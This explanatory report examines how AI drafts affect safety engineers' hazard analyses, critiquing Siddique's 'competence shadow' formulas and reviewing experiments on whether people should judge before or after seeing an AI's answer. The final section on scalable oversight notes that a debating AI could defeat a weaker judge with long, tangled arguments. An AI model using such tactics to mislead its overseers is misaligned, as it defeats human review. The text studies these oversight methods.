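Someone who knows enough to spot a hazard may still leave it off the list because they read an AI's draft before thinking for themselves. Siddique calls this loss the "competence shadow" and models it mathematically in the same work that describes the elder-care robot. The model covers only errors of omission. It uses assumed values rather than measurements, and some of the published results do not follow from its formulas.

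### Five kinds of competence

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts. Domain knowledge covers the physics of a system and how its failures spread. Standards expertise covers the rules and the route to certification. Operational experience comes from debugging real products and investigating incidents. Contextual understanding means knowing how the same failure can be trivial in one setting and deadly in another. Judgement is the ability to estimate severity and likelihood, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened.

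Few people are strong in all five. A compliance specialist may know the car industry's safety standard by heart but not understand vehicle control systems well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. A test engineer may have seen hundreds of failures but know little about certification.

Siddique thinks language models do best with standards and documentation, and lack operational experience, contextual understanding and judgement. More documents would not close most of that gap, because people build these abilities through years of feedback from real consequences. Whether AI systems can acquire something equivalent is an open question. If Siddique is right, an AI's draft will tend to omit the hazards that people learn about by watching real users.

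### How a draft narrows the search

A draft's headings influence what the engineer thinks of as a hazard. If the robot's draft is organised around mechanical failure and collision, the engineer will easily think of another way a joint could jam, but less easily of a resident mistaking the robot for an intruder. Siddique assumes that, with this framing, the engineer can still think of 80 per cent of the possible hazards.

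Checking the draft also takes effort that could go into searching for missing hazards. Checking has a clear end and produces visible progress, whereas a search might go on all afternoon and find nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking, and uses 0.3 as the share left for searching.

Even when engineers think of something new, they may doubt themselves and drop it because the AI did not list it. Siddique assumes that they keep 70 per cent of such findings.

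Managers add to the problem when they shorten the schedule because the AI produced a draft in minutes. In Siddique's example, they cut a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours. Because the resulting gaps go unnoticed, managers may feel free to cut the next schedule further.

Siddique multiplies these values because each one reduces the ability left by the others. Framing, checking and self-doubt together give α = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Multiplying by γ = 0.6 for the shorter schedule gives about 0.10, so the engineer keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed.

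### The formula for AI-first review

In AI-first review, the approver sees the AI's output before forming a judgement. According to Siddique, this is the default in safety engineering because it seems efficient to let the AI do most of the work and have a person check it.

A hazard can reach the final list in two ways. The AI may find it, with probability q_AI, and Siddique assumes that the reviewer then always keeps it. Or the AI may miss it, with probability 1 − q_AI, and the reviewer may add it. A reviewer working alone would find it with probability q_h. After reading the draft on a shortened schedule, the reviewer finds it with probability α · γ · q_h. The expected share of all hazards that reach the list, Q, is therefore

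Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · α · γ · q_h.

Siddique supposes that the engineer alone would find 85 per cent of hazards and the AI alone 65 per cent:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

Of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and misses 35. An engineer unaffected by the draft would find about 30 of those 35, bringing the list to about 95. Under the assumed conditions, the engineer finds only three, so the list has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the 85 the same engineer would have listed without any AI.

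Most of the loss comes from the effort spent on checking. When Siddique applies the factors one after another, the expected share falls from 0.95 to 0.89 because of framing, to 0.72 because of checking, to 0.70 because of self-doubt and to 0.68 because of the shorter schedule. The schedule's effect is this small only because it is applied last. If it were applied first, it would lower the share from 0.95 to 0.83.

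### Three other ways of working

Siddique compares AI-first review with three alternatives. In one of them, several engineers and the AI each analyse the robot without seeing the others' work, and a lead analyst merges the lists. This is close to blind parallel review, in which person and AI judge separately and a fixed procedure settles disagreements. For *k* engineers, the formula is

Q = 1 − ρ · q_shared − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)^k (1 − q_AI).

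The term ρ · q_shared stands for hazards that everyone misses, including the AI. Siddique sets ρ, the correlation between the analysts' blind spots, at 0.3 and q_shared, the probability of a shared blind spot, at 0.4. The last term covers hazards that they all miss independently. With three engineers, Q is 0.88.

Another option restricts the AI to clerical work such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards. The engineers do all the safety reasoning, so the result is close to their unaided 0.85. Siddique subtracts a little for cases where a task that looked clerical turns out to involve safety judgement, to get 0.84. The AI saves 30 per cent of the time on the clerical part.

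The remaining arrangement has the engineer complete an analysis alone and then ask the AI to look for gaps. It is a form of independent-first review, in which the approver records a judgement before seeing the AI's output and may then revise it. The AI can find hazards among the 15 per cent that the engineer missed, but Siddique assumes that reading the engineer's list narrows the AI's search by 30 per cent and that the engineer accepts only 70 per cent of its valid suggestions:

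Q = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90.

AI-first review is by far the worst choice on these figures. Siddique concludes that whether an AI system improves or degrades a safety analysis depends on how people use it.

### Correcting the comparison

Siddique also works out how good the AI must be for AI-first review to match the engineer alone. Setting Q equal to q_h and solving for q_AI gives

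q_AI = q_h(1 − α · γ) / (1 − α · γ · q_h).

Siddique puts this threshold at 0.74, and the revised version of 27 March 2026 repeats that figure. But the stated values give 0.764 divided by 0.914, which is about 0.84. The mistake matters because Siddique wants the independent assessors who certify products to use the threshold as a test. An AI that found 74 per cent of hazards would pass, but the formula predicts that the reviewed list would contain only 76 per cent of them, nine points below what the engineer would find alone.

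The comparison between arrangements also compares one AI-first reviewer with three independent engineers. Siddique gives a version of the AI-first formula for several reviewers, so the arrangements can be compared with equal numbers of people.

| Arrangement | Published figure | With one person | With three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, people review | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Independent analyses, merged | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
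| AI for clerical tasks only | 0.84 | 0.84 | not modelled |
| Person first, AI looks for gaps | 0.90 | 0.90 | not modelled |

Independent analysis still leads AI-first review by about 15 points when both use the same number of people, down from the published 20. The extra people therefore explain only a small part of its advantage over AI-first review, but nearly all of its advantage over the single unaided engineer. The three engineers in the merged arrangement would still score 0.88 if the AI found nothing.

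The figure of 0.84 for one engineer is too low because the formula is flawed. A merged list contains everything the engineer found, so it must cover at least the engineer's own 85 per cent. The formula subtracts the shared misses, 12 hazards in every 100, in addition to the 15 that the engineer misses, although those 12 should be counted among the 15. With that correction, one engineer and the AI working separately would find between 85 and 88 per cent of the hazards.

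The published figures also account for time pressure in only one arrangement. Siddique writes that shorter schedules also affect the independent and person-first arrangements, though perhaps less, but leaves γ out of both calculations. If managers cut the engineer's time by 40 per cent before the person-first analysis, the result for that arrangement falls from 0.90 to about 0.67, slightly below AI-first review. Writing the list first protects the engineer from the AI's framing, but the engineer still needs enough time to write it.

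### How much depends on the assumed values

Siddique says that the values are illustrative, that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and that experiments should come next, but also maintains that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values. They do for the strength of the shadow. If the engineer alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent, AI-first review does worse than the engineer alone whenever the reviewer retains less than about two-thirds of their ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique assumes they retain a tenth, so the effect could be several times weaker and still do harm.

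Multiplying the factors may exaggerate the loss. If deference and inattention overlap, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, separate factors for self-doubt and checking partly count the same loss twice. Even if checking were the only factor, the result would be 0.74, well below 0.85. But the value for checking is doubtful, because Siddique assumes that an engineer who has 30 per cent of the time to search finds 30 per cent as much. People often find the obvious things early, so the real loss could be smaller.

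The conclusion depends much more on how far the engineer is ahead of the AI. In this model, AI-first review cannot do worse than the engineer alone if the AI finds at least as many hazards as the engineer. If the AI finds more than about 91 per cent of the hazards, AI-first review also does better than person-first review, where the engineer rejects some of the AI's valid suggestions. In *A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried various ways of working with ChatGPT on a hazard analysis of automatic emergency brakes and an electricity management system. They concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable without human intervention but might outperform human experts with careful design. Models have improved a great deal since, so it is not safe to assume that the engineer has a 20-point lead.

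The engineer's 85 per cent also needs evidence, which is hard to obtain. Siddique defines Q as a share of all the hazards a system has, but argues that nobody can know all of them before deployment. Researchers have used incident records as a partial substitute. Suokas and Pyy, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a data bank, to test hazard analyses against them.

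A hospital study of this kind produced a much lower figure than 85 per cent. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams from different professions separately analysed how two hospitals gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which people list how each step of a process could fail and score the risks. The teams identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years, or 59 per cent.

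If q_h were 0.59, Siddique's formula would put AI-first review at 0.67, so reading the AI's draft first would improve on the unaided analysis. The hospital figure can't replace Siddique's, because it counts reported incidents rather than distinct hazards, and the AI's 65 per cent is also a guess. But the calculation shows that the central result can reverse at plausible values. A company therefore needs to know how well its own engineers do without AI before it can tell whether AI-first review makes their analysis worse.

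### Hazards that everyone misses

In the formula for independent analysis, the chance that every engineer independently misses a hazard shrinks towards zero as more engineers join, but the 12 per cent for shared blind spots stays the same. Q therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and three engineers already come within a tenth of a percentage point of that limit.

The person-first arrangement appears to beat this ceiling, at 0.90, only because Siddique's formula leaves out shared blind spots. If the same shared blind spots apply here, the AI cannot catch 12 of the 15 hazards that the engineer misses. It can help only with the other three, so the result falls to about 0.86 and the lead over independent analysis disappears.

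Changing the order of work cannot recover a hazard that lies outside the experience of everyone involved. This is hard to see in the AI-first formula because it uses a single number for the engineer's ability, although Siddique began by arguing that competence has five dimensions. Suppose that 90 of the robot's 100 hazards are mechanical and ten concern dementia, and that the engineer alone would find 85 of the mechanical ones and none of the others. The average is still 0.85, but q_h is zero for the dementia hazards, and it stays zero whether or not it is multiplied by α and γ. The engineer will add none of the ten to the list, before or after reading the draft, however much time is available.

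Bringing in someone with different experience changes the probability of a shared blind spot, which adding engineers cannot do. If a dementia nurse on the team halved that probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 0.88 to 0.94. The size of the improvement is invented, like the other values, but under the formula any reduction in that probability raises the ceiling.

The hospital study found that a mixed team can still have blind spots. Seven of the nine incidents that the teams had not anticipated were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the hospitals' own records. Hospital staff know that patients sometimes miss a dose, so the teams probably didn't lack the knowledge. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams need sources of information beyond their own experience, and here the incident database would have supplied the missing item. A new kind of home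 robot may not have such a database yet.

### When the AI's entries are wrong

Siddique's formulas treat every hazard on the AI's list as real, so the model contains no errors of commission. Evidence from the chemical industry's main method of hazard analysis suggests this is a large simplification.

The method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a design into parts, states what each part should do, and applies a fixed set of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to find ways the part could deviate from that. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, works through the example of pumping fuel from a tanker to a ship. Under "no flow", the team notes that someone may have left the pump's inlet valve closed. The pump would then run dry and could be damaged, leak fuel into the sea and perhaps start a fire. The team records the existing safeguards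 and recommends a device that switches off the pump if it runs dry.

The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s because it found that the quality of its reviews depended too heavily on who took part. The method's guidewords help, but ASEMS Online still lists dependence on the team's knowledge among its disadvantages. For the robot, "no response to the alarm" would lead straight to the dementia hazard, provided someone had thought to include the resident's response as part of the system.

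Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each produce complete HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, yet Siddique cites this study as finding that only 19 to 37 per cent of scenarios were valid. On a worksheet with 34 scenarios, close to Gemini's average, that would mean between six and thirteen valid ones. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which require people to act, and offered little variety in other ways to reduce risk.

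q_AI is the share of real hazards that the AI lists. The validity figures don't give its value, because they measure how many of the listed scenarios are valid. An AI could list every real hazard along with twice as many invalid ones. Siddique's measure of quality has no penalty for invalid entries, so it would give this list a perfect score, but the engineer would have to sort through all the entries.

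Invalid entries could strengthen or weaken the competence shadow. Removing them takes time, which leaves even less for finding what is missing. But an engineer who has just deleted twenty absurd scenarios may be less inclined to assume that the AI thought of everything, and so could feel less self-doubt. If a draft resembles an expert's worksheet as closely as these did, the engineer might not become suspicious without reading each scenario carefully.

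False entries are easier to manage when people have already done their own analysis. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four models for new ways an automated radiotherapy planning system could fail. Experts had already analysed the system twice, and the later analysis had found 290 possible failures. The models proposed 190. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and removed 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not included.

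Most of the 79 failures were minor. The experts gave them an average risk score of 36 on a scale that runs to 1,000, while the models had given the same failures an average of 110. Three exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125, and all three concerned unclear responsibility for checking the system's work. The highest-scoring failure was that staff might skip their own quality checks because they assumed the software had already done them. There was no comparison group, so a fresh team of people might have found these failures too.

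## What experiments show about who should judge first

Siddique's formulas suggest that reading the AI's draft before judging is harmful, but they rest on assumed values. Several research teams have measured how the order of judging and reading affects real people, mostly in medicine, with conflicting results. Of two randomised trials published in autumn 2026, one found that judging first protected trainee teachers from misleading advice, while the other found that it gave no overall protection to physicians listening to heart sounds.

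### The three orders and what they cost

In AI-first review, the safety engineer records a judgement only after seeing the AI's draft, so nobody can tell afterwards what they would have thought without it.

In independent-first review, the engineer writes their own list before opening the AI's. In the final version, they may drop anything they wrote earlier, including the parts that were right.

In blind parallel review, the engineer cannot defer to the AI because they never learn what it proposed. Someone else compares the two lists and resolves the differences.

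Showing people the AI's answer before they judge has saved little time in experiments on short tasks, even though it spares them from producing an answer from nothing. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, timed veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and both orders took about 190 seconds per image on average. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had clinicians diagnose written cases with a language model. Those who saw the AI's opinion first took 631 seconds per case and those who judged first took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions, the judge-first time rose to 723 seconds, about 15 per cent longer than AI-first.

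Neither task resembles a hazard analysis. If an unaided analysis takes 40 hours, as in Siddique's example, an independent judgement on the whole robot takes the full 40, plus time to compare the result with the AI's list. The company may get a better list this way, but it saves no time. It could reduce the time needed by asking for an independent judgement only on the parts where a missed error could kill someone. Blind parallel review also takes 40 hours, plus time for someone to settle the differences. It saves labour only where the AI replaces one of two people who would otherwise both do the work.

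### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system that people have reason to trust begins to fail. They describe all 48 German-speaking participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

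Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, with two visual displays of each sound on screen, and classified the sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in earlier validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In that last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

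Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. While the AI was reliable, the participants did worse than the AI alone. Once the AI deteriorated, they did better than it did, but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing its answers. People and AI together did worse in all four blocks than whichever of the two was better alone.

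*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did not outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 studies behind that average and argues that it is too pessimistic because experimenters have paid too little attention to human learning.

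Judging first made no overall difference in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, the participants who judged first scored 52 per cent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers. Accuracy was therefore the same as the catch rate, and random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The AI's answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right, so every time someone in the judge-first group switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one.

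Some of the participants' first classifications were correct, so changing them could introduce errors. The accuracy of these first classifications did not decline significantly across the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them did, and it fell earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the system.

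By the end the AI had been wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings. Only six participants, or 12.5 per cent, mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed.

The trial is better evidence that judging first can fail than that it does harm. Each group had 24 people and the last block had ten recordings, so the averages are rough. The 13-point gap between the groups in that block is about 1.75 times its standard error, which on its own would not pass the usual significance test. Everyone also went through the four blocks in the same order, so the effect of a failing AI cannot be separated from tiredness or from doubts built up earlier. In the last block, the AI's answers and the mismatched pictures changed together, and either could have caused the result.

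The conditions were artificial in other ways too. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no clinical history, and nearly half reported no professional experience, although adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions. The AI also failed completely within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault may be slight or intermittent. A slight fault should be harder to notice than a total one, so this limitation gives little reason to expect better detection in practice.

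### Older experiments in favour of judging first

The idea that people should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's owes much to a crowdsourced experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The paper calls these three obstacles "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine, and they are meant to make people think.

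When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With an obstacle in the way, they picked it 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI. The obstacles more than tripled the success rate but closed less than half of the gap with people who had no AI.

The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't show that having them record an answer works better than a 30-second wait. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with an obstacle (57 per cent) as without one (56 per cent), so the participants who did better when the AI was wrong must have lost some of its help when it was right. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

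*Who Goes First?* tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists doing their own kind of work. Each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the judge-first group 65 per cent. The difference came mostly from minor findings. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent.

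Fogliato and colleagues report overall accuracies of 91 and 90 per cent, but these figures are not very informative because only about 7 per cent of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have been about 93 per cent accurate. It is more useful to compare the groups on findings where experts usually agree. When the AI was wrong about these, the AI-first group was right 62 per cent of the time and the judge-first group 66 per cent. With so few radiologists, this gap could be due to chance.

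After seeing the AI's results, the judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those the AI had disagreed with. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague, wanting a second opinion on 9 per cent of the critical findings that they had reported and the AI had not flagged, compared with 22 per cent in the AI-first group. Once they had made up their minds, they seem to have assumed that the AI was wrong when it disagreed. This protected them from its errors, but they got little from its help and rated it as less useful.

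### Two recent trials with language models

The strongest recent evidence for judging first comes from a study of trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them 12 short classroom scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading advice was to treat this pupil as disengaged and call on pupils at random.

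| Advice | Judged first, then saw the AI's advice | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% correct | 37.3% correct |
| Correct | 65.2% correct | 66.2% correct |

The trainees who saw the AI's advice first reproduced the misleading plan and reason in full 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who judged first. When the advice was misleading, the trainees who saw it first did clearly worse than a separate group that worked without AI, but those who judged first did not.

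In Yan's experiment, the AI-first trainees also answered twice, with a prompt in between to reread the scenario, so a second look alone does not explain why the others did better. Forming an answer before seeing the advice seems to have helped, though Yan notes that the experiment cannot show by what mental process.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often trainees changed their minds. Among those who judged first, 10.3 per cent of answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice, and 19.5 per cent went from wrong to right after correct advice. For each scenario, about half the trainees received correct advice and the rest received misleading advice, so their first answers should have been equally accurate in both conditions. On that assumption, trainees abandoned between a sixth and a quarter of their correct first answers after misleading advice and corrected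 between a third and just over half of their wrong ones after correct advice, so they revised more readily when the advice was good.

The trial has weaknesses. Yan did not preregister the analysis, the scenarios came in a fixed order, and the correct answers were the opinions of seven experts. The small difference under correct advice was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real disadvantage. All the advice was also about a few written options, whereas a hazard analyst starts with none.

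*From tool to teammate* studied a task closer to open-ended work, and its result leans towards the opposite conclusion. Everett and colleagues randomised 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, into two groups. The AI-first group read diagnoses and next steps proposed by a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered first using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

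Physicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary references alone, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first opinion. The three-point difference between the AI going first and going second was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent.

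These scores cover both good and bad AI advice, so we can't tell from them how often physicians caught the AI's errors in either order. They do show that physicians who judge first can improve their answers by revising. After the judge-first physicians saw the AI's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The gap between clinicians and AI was even larger in another trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Clinicians working on difficult kidney cases had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2 per cent of the time without AI and 57.5 per cent with it. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, reached 77.1 per cent alone. Clinicians seldom changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. With an AI this accurate, bad suggestions were fairly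 rare, and clinicians lost much more accuracy by not following good suggestions than by following bad ones.

### Why the results differ

Accuracy when the AI was wrong is the closest thing these experiments offer to a common measure.

| Experiment | AI's answer first | Person's judgement first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 8% | 27%, all three obstacles together | 49% |
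| Dog X-rays, clearer findings (Fogliato and colleagues) | 62% | 66% | not measured |
| Classroom scenarios (Yan) | 37% | 54% | no significant difference from judging first |
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 65% | 52% | above 58% |

Suppose that a person working alone would reject a share *h* of the AI's wrong outputs, and that on seeing the AI's answer they abandon a share *d* of those rejections. If a wrong answer from the AI never helps anyone, the catch rate under independent-first review is

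*c* = *h*(1 − *d*).

Sound first judgements make *h* large, but approvers still have to keep them. In the meal experiment, *h* was 49 per cent. If the people who answered first ended up near the 27 per cent average for all three obstacles, they gave up about 45 per cent of their correct answers. Yan's trainees gave up at most a quarter of theirs, and the veterinary radiologists changed almost nothing. Participants in the heart-sound trial judged well at first but abandoned enough of those judgements to finish close to chance.

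It is less clear why some people keep their own judgment and others defer to the AI. The veterinary radiologists were professionals with a median of nine years' experience, doing a task they do every day. The heart-sound participants rated their own listening skill as middling on average, and had just read that the AI was right 96 per cent of the time. The material may matter too. A trainee teacher who doubts the AI's advice can go back to the scenario and point to the sentence about note-taking, whereas someone listening to a faint murmur has much less to check the advice against. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations are only plausible.

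The AI's accuracy explains much of the remaining difference between the results. Yan made half of the advice misleading, so judging first had many chances to help. If only 5 per cent had been wrong, the 16-point gain under misleading advice would have added 0.8 of a point to overall accuracy, and the one-point loss under correct advice, if that loss is real, would have subtracted 0.95. Overall accuracy would have been about the same in either order, even though judging first caught far more errors. Everett and colleagues compared total scores using an AI that outscored the physicians by 12 points, so a small advantage for AI-first is to be expected and is compatible with Yan's result.

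The best order therefore depends on the approver's purpose. If the aim is the best average answer and the AI is stronger than the person, reading the AI's answer first does little harm and may help. For catching rare, serious errors, Yan's trial supports having the approver judge before seeing the AI's answer. The heart-sound trial indicates that this order offers no protection if the approver can quietly withdraw the first judgement.

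### What breast screening does about disagreement

Many European breast-screening programmes have two readers examine every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. In some programmes the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. In others neither reader can see the other's, which is blind parallel review with a second person in place of the AI.

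Under the rule for disagreements, a reader who sees a suspicious shadow records it without having to weigh that impression against a colleague's confidence or a machine's advertised accuracy. If the readings disagree, the case goes to someone else. An instruction to be independent cannot do this. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, the person with the correct answer also had to decide whether to overrule the AI, and nobody else learned of the disagreement.

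In an invented example, the AI rates 100 hazards of the elder-care robot as high or low in severity and gets 10 wrong. The engineer, rating them separately, gets 7 of those 10 right but makes 9 mistakes among the other 90, so the two lists differ on 16 hazards. An arbiter who judges all 16 correctly fixes seven of the AI's errors, leaving the three on which the engineer agreed with the AI. If the same engineer instead sees the AI's ratings first and has the final say, they might accept three of the seven wrong ratings they caught when working separately. Six of the AI's errors would then remain, and no one else would receive a record of any disagreement.

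This method requires a complete second set of ratings and 16 decisions by an arbiter, who must be skilled enough to make them well. The arbiter should probably not know which rating came from the AI. The Greek teachers who corrected a harsh grade changed it slightly less when they believed an AI had proposed it.

The three shared errors are the weak point. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of AI as one of the readers of eye photographs, also observes that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. It recommends judging such an AI by how well it complements its human partners and by the results after arbitration, as well as by its accuracy when working alone. A company choosing between two AI systems for hazard analysis might therefore do better with the slightly less accurate one,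 if its mistakes are ones the engineer would recognise.

When two lists of hazards differ, it is usually because an item appears on only one of them. A sensible rule would be to keep every such item until someone with the relevant knowledge gives a written reason to remove it. Settling differences by a vote, or by asking the engineer to think again, would bring back the pressure to conform.

The AI also has to judge independently of the person. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of the physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. They did in 3 per cent of cases when the AI had gone first, and in 48 per cent when the physician had pasted in their own answers beforehand, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard those answers. Siddique assumed an effect of this kind in the model of person-first review, and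 this result is some evidence for it. The company can easily avoid it by having the AI finish its list before anyone shows it the engineer's.

Evidence from diagnosis also supports combining separate judgements by rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups that combined people and AI systems gave the best diagnoses. How staff and patients would accept such a system in practice remains uncertain.

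A different proposal is to show the AI's answer only to people who need it. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar told the meeting that AI help worked best when clinicians were unsure and the AI was confident. He suggested letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and offering them its help only when they are unsure. This would save a great deal of time, but nobody would review the AI's confident errors, and clinicians would have to know when they should be unsure.

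### When the first judgement is a guess

None of these experiments asked competent people to judge something outside their own field, so we can only infer what the results imply about errors there. The closest evidence is that Yan's trainees who scored well on a test beforehand did much better in the main task. Yan did not report whether judging first helped the weaker trainees less.

Writing an answer before seeing the AI's draft does not give the engineer knowledge they lack, but it does show the company where the gap is. Suppose the company asks the engineer, before they open the draft, to write down how a resident with dementia might respond to each warning signal. If the engineer writes nothing, or only that the user should read the manual, the company learns that it needs another approver for this part of the list. Under AI-first review it would probably not learn this, because the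 engineer would find a passage on dementia reasonable, and if the draft had no such passage, the subject would never come up.

When a form asks for a rating, a guess can look like a judgement. An engineer who guesses between "high" and "low" will disagree with about half of the AI's wrong ratings, which looks like a respectable catch rate, but also with about half of its correct ones. In blind parallel review, those false alarms would overwhelm the arbiter. Asking for a confidence score would not reliably separate guesses from judgements, because the heart-sound participants lost confidence while their unaided accuracy held steady. It would be more useful to ask engineers what they based the rating on, such as a test result, an incident or a resident they have watched.

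Recording a guess may even do some harm. Yan suggests that people may become committed to their first answer, and the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise fits that idea. An engineer who has rated a moving arm as low in severity might then reject an AI rating of "critical" that was correct for a person with dementia.

For errors outside the engineer's experience, the company should use the engineer's first judgement to decide who reviews that part of the list, not as a vote against the AI. If the engineer's page has nothing under dementia, the company should send the robot's specification to a dementia nurse and hold back the AI's draft until the nurse has written down what could go wrong.

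## Helping an approver who lacks the experience

Not every company can find a dementia nurse, and for some errors no suitable specialist exists. AI safety researchers have worked for years on a more extreme version of this problem, because they expect people will one day have to judge AI systems that know more than any human specialist. Their main proposal, called scalable or amplified oversight, is to have AI help the person judge.

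### Why checking might be easier than producing

Checking an answer can take far less skill than producing it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 times 97 works. Supporters argue that if AI systems could present more of their output in a form this easy to check, people could supervise work they could not do themselves.

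Nobody can confirm that a hazard list is complete, but one missing hazard is enough to show that it is incomplete. Suppose someone suggests to the engineer that a resident with dementia may not understand the alarm. The engineer had not thought of this, but can see that it matters and can call a care home to ask. Supporters of assisted oversight hope that AI can supply such examples, so that the approver only has to judge a specific claim.

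The simplest method is critique. An AI model reads the draft and lists what seems wrong or missing, and the approver judges each objection. The critic can be a second copy of the model that wrote the draft.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. For the robot, one system might defend a "low" severity rating for an unexpected arm movement while the other attacked it, and a good attack would bring up dementia even if the engineer had not thought to ask about it. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw. Debate could fail if one system makes an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, and theorists have proposed rule changes to address this.

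Other researchers want to divide a large question into small ones. The engineer may not know whether the list is adequate for a user with dementia, but can tell whether the alarm is a sound or a line of text, and whether someone who ignored it would be within reach of the arm. The AI then combines the answers.

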